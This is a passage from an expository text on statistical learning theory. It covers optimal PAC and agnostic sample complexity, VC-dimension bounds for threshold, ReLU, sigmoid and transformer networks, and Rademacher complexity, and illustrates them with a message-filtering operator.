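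The comparison can also be easy when L* is high. If the bad filter makes all the mistakes of the good one and errs on a further 1% of messages, the two disagree only on that 1%, where the good filter is always right. The first disagreement in the sample therefore shows which filter is better, so 688 messages are enough again, although L* is 5%.

### The extra logarithm

For a whole class of filters, the sample complexity also depends on the VC dimension. In the realizable case, Blumer and colleagues' upper bound for ERM has a factor ln(1/ε) that the lower bound lacks. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) summarizes earlier work showing that for some classes every proper learner needs this factor, but improper learners can avoid it.

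A class that theorists often use in such proofs shows why. It contains every filter that flags exactly 100 of 5,100 different messages, and its VC dimension is 100. Suppose the correct filter flags 100 messages that nobody ever sends, and the other 5,000 make up the traffic in equal shares, so every example is a harmless message. A proper learner must still flag 100 messages, and it can do no better than choose them from those missing from its sample. After 19,560 examples, the missing messages are the 100 that nobody sends and about 100 of the other 5,000. The learner cannot tell the two groups apart, so about 50 of the messages it flags are real traffic, and its error is about 50/5,000, or 1%.

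The logarithm arises because new messages turn up less and less often as sampling continues, so seeing all but 100 of 5,000 takes about 5,000 × ln 50 draws. An improper learner may choose a filter outside the class, such as one that flags nothing, which makes no mistakes in this example.

With linear filters, the operator can avoid the logarithm by choosing well among the filters that fit the sample. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) show in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that, under general conditions, a proper learner can achieve the optimal dependence on ε if and only if the dual Helly number, a quantity from discrete geometry, is bounded. For linear filters, they prove an optimal bound for the support vector machine, an efficient method that returns the separating filter with the widest gap between the two groups of examples.

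### Removing it by voting

For classes in general, the known remedies train several filters on different parts of the sample and combine them, most by majority vote. They build on Hans Simon's observation about two filters making the same mistake. Suppose the first filter errs on 2% of messages, and the second fits 100,000 examples that are independent of the first filter. About 2,000 of those examples fall where the first filter is wrong, and the second labels all of them correctly. It therefore seldom errs there, so the two filters are seldom wrong together.

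Simon trained his voters on separate data sets and reduced the logarithm to a very slowly growing function. Hanneke removed it by letting the training sets overlap, so that each filter is trained on more data. His algorithm divides the sample into quarters, sets the first aside, and forms three groups, each containing two of the other three quarters. It then divides the first quarter in the same way, extending each group into three larger ones, and repeats this until at most three messages are left, which go into every group. With 1,024 messages, this produces 243 training sets, each containing about two thirds of the sample. The algorithm trains one filter on each set and classifies messages by majority vote.

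Practitioners were already using a simpler voting method, *bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It draws random training sets from the sample with replacement, trains a predictor on each and combines their predictions by vote. Larsen's *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) proves that bagging also has the optimal sample complexity in the realizable case, up to a constant factor.

The simplest vote of all has three steps:

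1. Split the sample into three equal blocks.
2. Train one filter on each block, using any fixed method that returns a member of the class with no mistakes on its block.
3. Label each new message by majority vote.

In the example with 5,100 messages, 19,560 examples split into three blocks of 6,520. If each filter chooses at random among the messages missing from its block, it errs on about 1.9% of the traffic, nearly twice as much as a single filter trained on all the examples. But two filters rarely choose the same wrong message, so the vote errs on about 0.1%.

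The training method may favour the same messages in every block, so a proof cannot assume that its choices are random. In *Majority-of-Three* (2024), Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that the vote has the optimal expected error whatever the method. Their high-probability bound was slightly too large, and they conjectured that a better analysis would close the gap. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy confirmed this in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026).

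Their proof starts from the fact that the vote is wrong only where at least two filters are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of the three pairwise overlaps. To bound an overlap with high probability, they imagine drawing about ln(1/δ) test messages and calculate the chance that both filters err on all of them. The two blocks are independent, so for any given test messages this chance is the square of the chance that one filter errs on all of them.

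They then add the test messages one at a time. An input is risky if a filter that errs on the earlier messages errs on this input too with probability above a. Few inputs can be risky, because otherwise the training block would contain many of them, and a filter that labels all of those correctly is unlikely to err on a large share of the rest. For a single filter, adding up these limits over all values of a leaves a logarithm because of the many inputs with a small chance of error. Squaring makes those chances negligible, which removes the logarithm. Rawal first had a longer proof, and the two authors found this shorter one while exploring alternatives with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In an informal test, the same model had not produced a complete proof from the problem statement alone.

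### A bound that depends on L*

In the agnostic worst case, ERM by itself attains the optimal order of sample complexity, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, attributes this result to Michel Talagrand's 1994 work. Zou's own learner achieves the same order for classes whose members may leave some inputs unlabelled.

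But that optimum is for the hardest distributions, where L* is large. If L* is known to be small, the best possible bound is lower. No learner can guarantee a risk below

L* + c · ( √( L* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m )

for every class and distribution, where c is a fixed constant. With L* = 0 only the second term is left, which gives the realizable rate. Otherwise the square root eventually dominates. This is the same division into two terms as in the comparison of two filters, with d + ln(1/δ) in place of the confidence factor.

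For the operator, d + ln(1/δ) is about 106.9. Leaving out all constants, the number of messages is about

- 10,700 if L* = 0, from 106.9/ε,
- 53,000 if L* = 0.05, from the square-root term alone, 0.05 × 106.9/ε²,
- 1.07 million for the worst-case formula, 106.9/ε².

These figures are useful only for comparison with one another. If the best linear filter misclassifies 5% of messages, the operator needs about five times the data needed when some linear filter is perfect, and about a twentieth of the amount the worst-case formula gives.

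ERM comes close to this bound but does not reach it. Hanneke and colleagues show that, for some classes and over nearly the whole range of L*, every proper learner has an excess risk larger by a factor of √ln(1/L*). The required sample size is therefore larger by a factor of ln(1/L*), which is about 3 when L* is 5%.

Their proof again uses the filters that flag exactly d messages. All messages are harmless, so each filter errs exactly on the messages it flags, and the best filter flags the d rarest. With d = 100 and L* near 5%, there are about 2,000 messages, and the 100 rarest are only slightly rarer than the others. A proper learner has to guess which they are from the counts in the sample. But many of the 1,900 ordinary messages will appear unusually seldom by chance, and the learner mistakes them for the rarest. The larger the pool, the more extreme these chance low counts are, which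 is where the logarithm comes from.

### Experts that disagree

Hanneke and colleagues also give an improper learner that avoids the factor unless L* is very small. They describe it as the first algorithm proved to do better than ERM in the agnostic case. It works with "experts", the filters whose risk is close enough to L* that ERM might return them.

If all the experts label nearly every message alike, ERM does well enough by itself, since it only has to compare them on the few messages where they differ. If two experts disagree often, the learner can use the disagreement to make the problem easier. Suppose each errs on 5% of messages and they disagree on 2%. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, and their error rates are equal, so each is wrong on half the disagreements, or 1% of all messages. They are both wrong on another 4% of all messages, so their error rate where they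 agree is only about 4.1%.

The learner sets aside the messages on which the pair disagrees and looks for another such pair among the rest. It repeats this until the remaining experts nearly agree or their error has fallen far enough. Then it uses fresh data to train two filters by ERM, one on the messages where every pair agreed and the other on those where some pair disagreed. To label a new message, it checks whether any pair disagrees and applies the corresponding filter. The filter for disagreements is trained on few examples and may be inaccurate, but it handles at most about 8L* of the traffic, so its inaccuracy adds little to the total error.

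This method has to divide the sample among many rounds, which leaves a factor of ln⁵(m/d) in the second term of the bound. That term dominates when L* is close to zero.

### Predicting one hidden label

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, August 2026) removed the last logarithms with a learner that matches the lower bound, up to a constant, at every L*. The learner does not require L* or δ as input.

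Their construction starts with a smaller task, in which the learner sees n messages and all but one of their labels and has to predict the missing one. Each possible labelling of the n messages can be treated as a corner of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two corners that differ in a single label. When one label is hidden, the others are consistent with exactly two corners, which share an edge. A prediction rule can therefore be represented by an arrow along each edge, pointing to the corner whose label the rule predicts.

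Now hide each of the n labels in turn. The rule makes a mistake whenever the arrow points away from the true corner, so its total number of mistakes equals the number of arrows leaving that corner. A good rule needs arrows that leave no corner too often. If the best filter in the class makes k mistakes on the true labelling, some mistakes are unavoidable, and Mathiasen and colleagues prove that arrows exist for which the total is at most

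k + 120√(dk) + 7202d.

The coefficient of 1 on k matters most here. Philip Long's earlier construction had a coefficient of 15, so with L* at 5% it could only guarantee an error of at most about 75%.

To find the arrows, the proof uses a learner that fits a filter to a random half of the messages and predicts a hidden label outside that half. The two corners of an edge agree on every visible label, so the fitted filter is the same for both, and its prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaging over the random halves divides one mistake between the two corners, for example 0.7 to one and 0.3 to the other. The proof bounds these shares using the corner's distance from the class and the class's ability to fit random labels, which is limited when the VC dimension is finite. It then uses Hall's theorem, a result about matching, to replace the fractions with whole arrows.

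This rule has a good average error, but that is not enough for a small δ. The full learner therefore applies the rule many times, first training on the first third of the sample, then adding one message at a time until it has used two thirds. It averages the resulting predictions to give each new message a score between −1 and 1, and uses the last third of the sample to choose the cut-off above which it flags a message. A simple majority vote could double the error, which does no harm if L* is zero but would turn a 5% error into 10%.

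### What "settled" means

These results have large constants. Mathiasen and colleagues' theorem has 2 · 10⁸ in front of both terms, and ln(48/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The table gives the sample sizes that the proven formulas yield for the operator in the realizable case.

| Learner | Growth with d and ε | Messages sufficient by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Any linear filter with no mistakes | (d/ε) · ln(1/ε) | 280,000 |
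| Hanneke's vote | d/ε | 19.8 million |
| Majority of three (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy) | d/ε | 107 billion |
| Leave-one-out learner (Mathiasen and colleagues) | d/ε | 2.2 trillion |

The results with the better rate give far larger numbers. Hanneke's guarantee becomes better than the one for ERM only beyond about 10²⁹⁹ messages. If L* is 5%, the constant in the newest theorem enters squared, and the formula gives about 2 · 10²¹ messages. For the same case, counting the filters stored in 32 bits per parameter showed that ERM needs at most 44.5 million. These constants come from the proofs, and the learners may do much better. Hanneke thought reducing his constant by more than about a factor of ten might require significant changes to the analysis, or even a different algorithm. "Settled" therefore means the dependence on d, ε, δ and L* is known up to a constant factor, and the older bounds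 are still more useful to an operator planning a data collection.

### Noise with limits, and labels without noise

A high L* does not always imply a slow rate. The introduction to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) lists several assumptions that fall between the realizable and agnostic cases. Two of them limit label noise and assume that the best possible rule belongs to the class.

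Under *Massart noise*, the more likely label for any combination of features has a probability above 1/2 by at least a fixed margin. Suppose that, for every combination of features, at least 90% of messages have the same label, and that one linear filter always predicts that label. This filter's error may be as high as 10%. Any other filter is wrong at least 90% of the time where it disagrees with the best one, so each percentage point of disagreement adds at least 0.8 points to its error. A filter whose error is 1 point higher than the best one's therefore disagrees with it on at most 1.25% of messages. Telling the two apart takes about 1,200 messages, compared with 20,000 for two filters that err on 10% and 11% of messages with no errors in common. With the noise limit fixed, the number of messages needed grows as 1/ε.

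*Tsybakov noise* allows some labels to be nearly random but restricts how common such messages are. The number of examples then grows as 1/ε raised to a power between 1 and 2, depending on how quickly messages become rarer as their labels approach a coin toss. Without some such limit, the learner may need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² even when the best possible rule is in the class, as in the coin examples of the last section.

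Ben-David and colleagues study the opposite situation, in which labels have no noise but the class may contain no filter that gets every label right. Whether the absence of noise helps the learner depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. If K is infinite, the learner may still need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². The inputs can be so numerous that none recurs, and if their fixed labels follow no pattern, the learner cannot distinguish the labels from random ones.

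If K is finite, inputs recur and the learner can memorize them. Ben-David and colleagues' learner returns the stored label for any input in the sample and uses a filter chosen by ERM for the rest. For fixed d and δ, the number of examples it needs grows as K^(1/3)/ε, up to logarithmic factors, compared with K/ε in earlier work. For some classes, no learner can do better. With two filters that disagree on 1,000 inputs, their explicit bound gives about 46,000 examples for the operator's ε and δ.

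The operator gains nothing from this, because linear filters on real-valued features have infinite diameter. Even with 99 yes/no features, one filter can flag everything and another can flag nothing, so K is 2⁹⁹ and its cube root is about 8.6 billion.

### Telling which case applies

An operator can refute realizability with a single sample. If some linear filter has a true risk of zero, then with probability 1 it makes no mistakes on the sample. So if no linear filter fits all the examples, the problem is not realizable. No filter can fit two messages with identical features and different labels. If the sample contains no such pair, the operator can check whether a linear filter fits by solving a system of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly.

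Zero training error on a sample that is small compared with the capacity of the class is no evidence of a low L*. The operator's linear filters shatter sets of 100 messages, so they can fit even labels from coin tosses, and with 200 messages in general position they can still fit such labels half the time. Ben-David and colleagues mention that deep neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are completely random.

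A larger sample gives evidence that L* is small but cannot show that it is zero. If L* is one in a million, the best filter has about a 76% chance of making no mistakes on 280,000 messages. But the operator does not need L* to be zero. The realizable bound limits the probability that any filter with a true risk above ε makes no mistakes on the sample, and this part of the proof does not assume that a perfect filter exists. A linear filter that makes no mistakes on 280,000 messages therefore has the same guarantee of at most 1% error. Realizability is needed only to ensure beforehand that such a filter will exist.

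If the best filter found makes mistakes, the operator can estimate L*. Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm estimates it from ERM's training error on the first third of the sample, which is within a factor of two of L* with high probability unless L* is very small. A test set gives an upper limit on L*, because L* is no higher than the true risk of any linear filter. If a linear filter makes no mistakes on 38,005 fresh messages, L* is at most about 0.02%, at the operator's confidence level.

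Noise conditions are harder to check. Asking several reviewers to label the same message shows how often people disagree about it. But the filter uses only 99 numbers per message, and two messages with the same numbers may have opposite labels even when all reviewers agree on each one. The operator would have to compare labels among messages with identical features, and with real-valued features there may be no such messages. The Massart and Tsybakov conditions, as used here, also require the best possible rule to be a linear filter, which even perfect agreement among labels would not show.

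## Counting capacity in neural networks

If the best linear filter makes too many errors, the operator may try a neural network. A network consists of many units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, applies a fixed *activation function* to the total and passes the result to units in later layers. The last unit's output determines the label. Below, W is the number of weights, including the offsets.

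Finding the largest set that a network shatters is rarely practical. A general way to get an upper limit on the network's VC dimension is to fix a set of inputs, vary the weights, and count how many different labellings result.

### Regions of weight space

A linear filter on a single feature x has a weight w and an offset b, so each filter is a point in the (w, b) plane. For a message with x = 3, the line 3w + b = 0 divides this plane into the filters that flag the message and those that do not. Three messages with different values of x give three lines through the origin, which cut the plane into six regions. All the filters in a region label the three messages identically, so the class produces six of the eight possible labellings and does not shatter the set. Two messages with different values of x give four regions and all four possible labellings, so the VC dimension is 2.

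The same argument works for a network, with a W-dimensional space in place of the plane and curved surfaces in place of the lines. Shattering m messages requires at least 2^m regions. If the number of regions grows only polynomially in m, it is less than 2^m for some m, and the VC dimension must be smaller than that m.

### Threshold units

A threshold unit outputs 1 if its total is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so it is a linear filter whose inputs may come from other units. Suppose the operator's network has ten threshold units that each take all 99 features as input, and an output unit that takes the outputs of those ten. Counting one bias per unit, the network has 10 × 100 + 11 = 1,011 weights.

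Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, count the labellings of such a network one unit at a time. Each of the ten hidden units has VC dimension 100, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it can label m messages in at most (em/100)^100 ways. Once all ten have done so, the output unit receives a fixed list of zeros and ones for each message, and it can label these lists in at most (em/11)^11 ways. The network's total is at most the product of these eleven numbers. For any network of N threshold units, the product simplifies to

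τ(m) ≤ (Nem/W)^W.

This is less than 2^m when m = 2W · log₂(eN), so the VC dimension is below that value. For the operator's network, this bound is about 9,900. Since N is smaller than W, the bound grows at most in proportion to W log W. Wolfgang Maass later proved that some threshold networks have a VC dimension of this order, so the logarithmic factor is not just an artifact of the counting method.

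Baum and Haussler also derive a sample size. If a network errs on at most a fraction ε/2 of the training examples, its true risk is at most ε, provided that

m ≥ (32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε).

The operator would need about 34 million messages, and the failure probability would be far below 0.001. The sample size grows roughly as 1/ε, as in the realizable case, although the network may make a few mistakes. Baum and Haussler say the constant 32 is undoubtedly an overestimate. They say a rule of thumb from the engineer Bernard Widrow, W/ε examples, appears to work fairly well in practice. It gives 101,100 messages. They also prove that the network has a VC dimension of at least 990, which implies that no learner can guarantee the operator's target with fewer than about 3,090 messages.

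An operator who starts with a large network and removes most of its connections needs fewer messages than the original number of weights would require, provided the limit on what remains is set before training. Suppose the network starts with a million connections, and training may keep at most 1,000 of them, feeding at most 11 units. The count must include the choice of which connections to keep, but this choice enters only through the logarithm. The guarantee then requires about 79 million messages, compared with more than 33 billion if all the connections might remain.

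### Units that pass on numbers

Most modern networks use units that output a number instead of a yes or no. The most common is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. It is *piecewise linear*, meaning its graph consists of straight pieces.

Take a network with a single input x, fixed at 1, and the output

w₃ · ReLU(w₁) + w₄ · ReLU(w₂).

If w₁ and w₂ are both positive, the output is w₁w₃ + w₂w₄. If only w₁ is positive, the output is w₁w₃, and if only w₂ is positive, it is w₂w₄. If neither is positive, the output is zero. The signs of w₁ and w₂ therefore divide the weight space into four regions, and in each region the output is a fixed polynomial in the weights.

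Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, apply this idea layer by layer; the journal version appeared in 2019. They use a result derived from work by Hugh Warren, which limits the number of sign patterns that m polynomials of degree D in n variables can produce to 2(2emD/n)^n, if n is at most m. Suppose the count has reached layer i, which has kᵢ units. Within each region found so far, the total at each of these units is a polynomial of degree at most i for each message. The signs of these m · kᵢ polynomials determine which units are active, so they split each region into at most

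2 · (2e · m · i · kᵢ / Wᵢ)^Wᵢ

smaller ones, where Wᵢ is the number of weights in layers 1 to i.

The exponent explains why depth matters. Once the outputs of the earlier threshold units are fixed, the next unit's output depends only on its own weights, so each weight counts once and the exponents add up to W. A ReLU unit's inputs still vary with every earlier weight, so a weight in the first layer counts again at every later layer, and the exponents can add up to nearly WL in a network with L layers. This gives an upper bound of order WL log W on the VC dimension. Earlier bounds for these networks were of order W² (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) and WL log W + WL² (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, 1998).

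Bartlett and colleagues show that this is nearly the best possible bound by building networks with a VC dimension of order WL log(W/L). The network stores n numbers with r binary digits each. Its input specifies a number and a digit position, and it outputs the digit there. Any labelling of the nr possible inputs can be written into the digits, so the network shatters them all. The one-parameter sine rule used the same method with unlimited digits. In a ReLU network, however, reading out more digits takes more layers or more units, because the output must switch between 0 and 1 about 2^r times as the stored number increases. A network of given size has too few straight pieces to do this for large r.

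### Smooth units and infinite dimension

The *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), was the most common activation function in the 1990s. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it has no straight pieces to count. In 1993 Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag used model theory, a branch of logic, to prove that sigmoid networks have a finite VC dimension. In *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (1997), Karpinski and Macintyre gave the first polynomial bound. They replaced Warren's count for polynomials with a theorem by Askold Khovanskii, which limits how many separate pieces the solution set of equations with exponentials can have. Their bound is of order (WU)², where U is the number of units. Since U can be nearly as large as W, this can grow as fast as W⁴.

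For the small network with 1,011 weights and 11 units, the largest term of this bound is about 124 million, compared with 9,900 for threshold units. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because Koiran and Sontag prove in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* that some sigmoid networks have a VC dimension of order W². They start with a network that stores n numbers of n digits each and can read out any digit. It combines threshold units with linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs. Networks with only one of these kinds of unit have a VC dimension of at most order W log W, but networks that combine them can reach order W². A sigmoid unit can approximate both kinds, because large weights make it almost a step and small weights keep it on the nearly straight part of its curve. Koiran and Sontag describe the remaining gap between W² and W⁴ as large.

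A smooth, increasing activation function does not guarantee a finite VC dimension. Karpinski and Macintyre cite Sontag's 1992 result that some activation functions only slightly more general than the sigmoid give an infinite VC dimension. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* describes an activation function that lets a network with two hidden layers, and width proportional to the number of inputs, approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. For any labelling of finitely many messages with different features, some continuous function equals 1 at the flagged messages and −1 at the others. A network that stays within 1/2 of this function produces the labelling, so the class of such networks, with a fixed number of weights, shatters sets of every size.

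### Scores instead of labels

Suppose reviewers grade each message from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the network has to predict the grade. Its output is now a number, so shattering needs a new definition. The class shatters inputs x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds t₁, …, tₘ, one for each input, such that for every subset of the inputs, some function in the class exceeds the threshold at exactly the inputs in that subset. The *pseudo-dimension* is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

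For example, the class of straight lines f(x) = wx + b has pseudo-dimension 2. A line can take any values at two distinct inputs, so the class shatters them with thresholds of zero. With three inputs, each input and its threshold give a point in the plane. If the middle point is on or above the segment joining the outer two, no line can pass above it while staying at or below both outer points. If it is below that segment, any line that passes above both outer points also passes above it. At least one pattern is therefore always missing, so the class cannot shatter three inputs.

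The pseudo-dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension of the labels that record whether each score is positive. For example, the class of all functions with values between 1 and 2 has only positive scores, so the VC dimension is 0, but the pseudo-dimension is infinite. For networks the difference is small. *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) explains that the pseudo-dimension is at most the VC dimension of a network with one more input and one more weight, because the threshold can become an extra input that the output unit subtracts.

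For losses between 0 and 1, a finite pseudo-dimension guarantees uniform convergence, and a short argument reduces this to the yes/no case. Suppose we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each message and count an error if the loss exceeds it. A loss of 0.3 then counts as an error with probability 0.3, so the expected error rate equals the average loss. The VC dimension of these yes/no events is the pseudo-dimension of the losses. Averaging over the random numbers cannot increase the expected largest gap between sample and true averages, so a bound on that expected gap for the yes/no events also holds for the losses.

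If the loss is the absolute difference between score and grade, checking whether it exceeds a threshold means comparing the score with two values, one above the grade and one below. The number of patterns on m messages is therefore at most the number that the network's scores can produce in 2m comparisons, and the region count limits that number. With enough messages, ERM returns a network whose average absolute error is within ε of the best in the class.

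### Transformers

Language models use an architecture called a transformer, which processes text as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, an *attention* step gives every position information from itself and earlier positions, and a feed-forward step processes the result. The same weights handle sequences of any length, so one might expect the number of training examples needed to be independent of the length T.

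In June 2026, Yang, Srebro and Li proved in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that, for one version of the architecture, the VC dimension depends on the number of tokens, T, but only logarithmically. For a transformer with W weights and L layers, it is at most of order WL log(TW), and for some transformers it is at least of order WL log(TW/L). Apart from unspecified constant factors, the bounds differ only by the L inside the logarithm. With a million weights, ten layers and 1,000 tokens, the two logarithms to base 2 are 29.9 and 26.6.

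The result assumes *hard attention*, in which each position scores the positions available to it and reads only from the one with the highest score, or averages those that tie. The feed-forward layers use ReLU units, the weights are exact real numbers, and the positional encodings are fixed in advance. Unlike most practical transformers, the model must not rescale values between layers.

The region-counting argument also applies to hard attention, because hard attention only adds comparisons. Where every comparison result and ReLU state is fixed, the output is again a polynomial in the weights. Comparing all pairs of scores at all positions takes on the order of T³ comparisons per attention unit, and the logarithm turns T³ into 3 log T.

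In the proof of the lower bound, the context serves as a table. With 1,025 tokens, 1,024 positions can hold every combination of ten labels, one per position. A number stored in the weights determines which position to read, so one look-up fixes ten labels. The network can repeat this in each of its L layers, for a number of input groups proportional to W.

Practical language models mostly use *softmax* attention, which weights all available positions using exponentials. These exponentials raise the same difficulty as the sigmoid. The best upper bound that Yang and colleagues know of for softmax transformers grows as a power of T, so the logarithmic result does not extend to them. Yang and colleagues also show that a similar bound applies to learning from examples that include all the intermediate tokens the model should generate.

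### A million weights and ten layers

Suppose the operator trains a ReLU network with 99 input features, nine hidden layers of 347 units and one output unit, for a total of 1,001,096 weights. The table shows the orders of the upper bounds for networks of about this size, omitting all constants and using base-2 logarithms.

| Type of network | Order of the bound | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
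| Threshold units | W log W | 20 million |
| ReLU units | WL log W | 200 million |
| Hard-attention transformer, 1,000 tokens | WL log(TW) | 300 million |
| Sigmoid units | (WU)² | 10¹⁹ |

Bartlett and colleagues also give an explicit formula for ReLU networks,

d ≤ L + (W₁ + … + W_L) · log₂(4eR · log₂(2eR)),

where R is the sum of i · kᵢ over the layers. For the operator's network, R is 15,625 and the sum in brackets is about 5.66 million, so the VC dimension is at most about 121 million. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the bound from symmetrization then requires about 340 billion messages in the realizable case.

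Counting the networks that can be stored gives a much smaller figure. At 32 bits per weight, a network is a string of about 32 million bits, and the finite-class formula requires 2.2 billion messages in the realizable case and 444 billion in the agnostic case. The VC dimension of the linear filters was far below their number of stored bits, but the upper bound on the network's VC dimension is nearly four times its number of stored bits. The bound allows for weights with unlimited digits, which the software cannot store.

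Some networks of this size do have a very large VC dimension. The digit-reading construction of Bartlett and colleagues gives an eight-layer ReLU network with a million weights and a VC dimension of at least 10.8 million, although it has about 900,000 inputs instead of 99. The lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues implies that no learner can guarantee the operator's target for that class with fewer than about 34 million examples. Sample sizes like these usually exceed the data available, and the guarantee then gives no information about the trained network. Zhao (2026) describes the bound in *From Approximation to Emergence* as valid but numerically loose.

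## Bounds that use margins and the observed data

The VC dimension gives such large sample sizes for neural networks partly because it doesn't depend on the distribution of messages or the score behind each label, both of which the operator can observe. The operator's linear filters have VC dimension 100 whether the traffic is highly varied or consists mostly of a few stock messages. Similarly, a filter flags a message whether its score is 0.001 or 50, and only the label affects the VC dimension.

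In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky argue that counting labellings cannot explain why networks predict well. Standard networks can fit every labelling of their training data, so the count is the same as for the class of all possible functions.

### Fitting random signs

*Empirical Rademacher complexity* measures a class on the sample actually drawn, by how well its members can fit random labels. To define it, we write labels as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and toss a fair coin for each message to give it a random sign σᵢ, also +1 or −1. Then

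Radₛ(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where E is the average over the coin tosses and the sample stays fixed. A single fixed filter matches half of the signs on average, so its complexity is 0. A class that shatters the sample can match all of them, so its complexity is 1.

For cut-offs on account age, three messages are few enough to calculate the complexity by hand. If the accounts have different ages, the cut-offs produce four labellings, with signs listed from the youngest account to the oldest: −−−, +−−, ++− and +++. Of the eight possible patterns of signs, four match a labelling exactly and score 1. For each of the other four, the best cut-off gets two signs right and one wrong, which scores 1/3. The average is 2/3. If all three accounts have the same age, a cut-off can only flag all the messages or none, and the complexity falls to 1/2. For a million messages from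 accounts of different ages, it is about 0.0016.

### From random signs to a risk bound

Let G be the largest amount by which any filter's true risk exceeds its empirical risk. Replacing one message in the sample changes every empirical risk by at most 1/m, so it changes G by at most 1/m. *McDiarmid's inequality* extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any quantity with this property. It implies that G exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). This bound equals δ when t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

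To bound the average of G, we reuse the second sample and the random swaps from the proof of the VC inequality. Replacing each true risk with the error rate on the second sample can only increase this average, and the swaps give each difference in losses a random sign. Separating the two samples gives twice the average Rademacher complexity of the losses. For the 0–1 loss, that complexity is half the complexity of the labels, so the factor of two cancels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter in H satisfies

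L(h) ≤ Lₛ(h) + E[Radₛ(H)] + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where E is now the average over samples. The operator cannot compute this average, but Radₛ(H) also changes little when one message changes. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the average with the observed value and the last term with 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). For a million messages and δ = 0.001, the last term rises from 0.0019 to 0.0058.

This bound depends on the observed traffic. If a million messages are copies of ten stock messages, the complexity is at most about 0.0025 for any class, even one of infinite VC dimension. The true risk of every filter is then at most 0.0084 above its empirical risk.

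### Removing the logarithm

Computing the complexity of a rich class exactly is usually impractical, so theorists bound it. If the class produces N labellings on the sample, *Massart's lemma* gives

Radₛ(H) ≤ √(2 · ln N / m).

Each labelling's match with the random signs is an average of m coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. The largest of N such averages grows only as √(ln N), and the Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds ln N by d · ln(em/d). For the linear filters and a million messages, the complexity is therefore at most 0.045. With this bound, about 29 million messages are enough to put every filter's empirical risk within one percentage point of its true risk, compared with 127 million from the VC inequality.

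The factor ln(em/d) grows with the sample because Massart's lemma uses the number of distinct labellings, even if some differ on only one message in a million. Such labellings match the random signs almost equally well. A *covering number* avoids counting them separately. It is the smallest number of filters needed for every filter in the class to disagree with at least one of them on no more than a given share of the sample.

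For a fixed share of allowed disagreement, the covering number of a VC class has an upper bound that does not depend on the sample size m. Suppose we collect as many linear filters as possible, N in total, such that every two disagree on more than 1% of the sample. Every other filter then disagrees with at least one of them on at most 1%, so the N filters form a cover. If we draw 200 · ln N messages at random from the sample, the chance of missing all the disagreements between a particular pair is at most 1/N². There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so some draw includes a disagreement for every pair. The N filters label the messages in that draw in N different ways, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits N to about 10³⁶⁶, however large the full sample is.

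*Chaining* combines covers at many scales. It reaches each filter through a series of approximations, starting with a rough one. The early steps are large, but there are few different ones. The later steps are numerous but small, so they add little to the match with random signs. Applying Massart's lemma to each step and adding up the results gives *Dudley's integral*, which for predictions between 0 and 1 is

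Radₛ(H) ≤ (12/√m) · ∫₀¹ √(ln N(u)) du.

N(u) is the covering number at distance u, where distance is the root-mean-square difference between predictions on the sample. For a VC class, ln N(u) grows like d · ln(1/u) as u shrinks, so the integral is finite and the complexity is at most a constant times √(d/m), without the logarithmic factor.

However, the constant is large. Mathiasen and colleagues use the version 60√(d/m) for their optimal learner. For the linear filters and a million messages, this bound is 0.6, and it is smaller than the bound from Massart's lemma only beyond about 10⁷⁸³ messages.

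### Margins

A filter's score f(x) is its weighted total before it becomes a label. The *margin* on an example is y · f(x), which is positive if the label is correct and large if the score is also far from zero. For a chosen margin γ, the *ramp loss* is 1 if the example's margin is zero or less, 0 if it is γ or more, and falls linearly in between. The ramp loss is never lower than the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the error rate. Its average on the sample is at most the share of messages with a margin below γ, including those that the filter mislabels.

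The ramp loss is useful because a small change in the score causes only a small change in the loss. By the *contraction lemma*, applying a function whose slope is at most 1/γ to every score multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. The proof replaces the function with multiplication by 1/γ, one message at a time. Averaging over that message's two signs leaves a difference between the losses of two filters, which is at most 1/γ times the difference between their scores.

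For linear scores, the complexity is easy to bound. Suppose that the weight vector has length (norm) at most B and every feature vector has length at most R, treating the offset as the weight of an extra feature with a constant value. For given signs, the best weight vector points in the same direction as Σσᵢxᵢ, so

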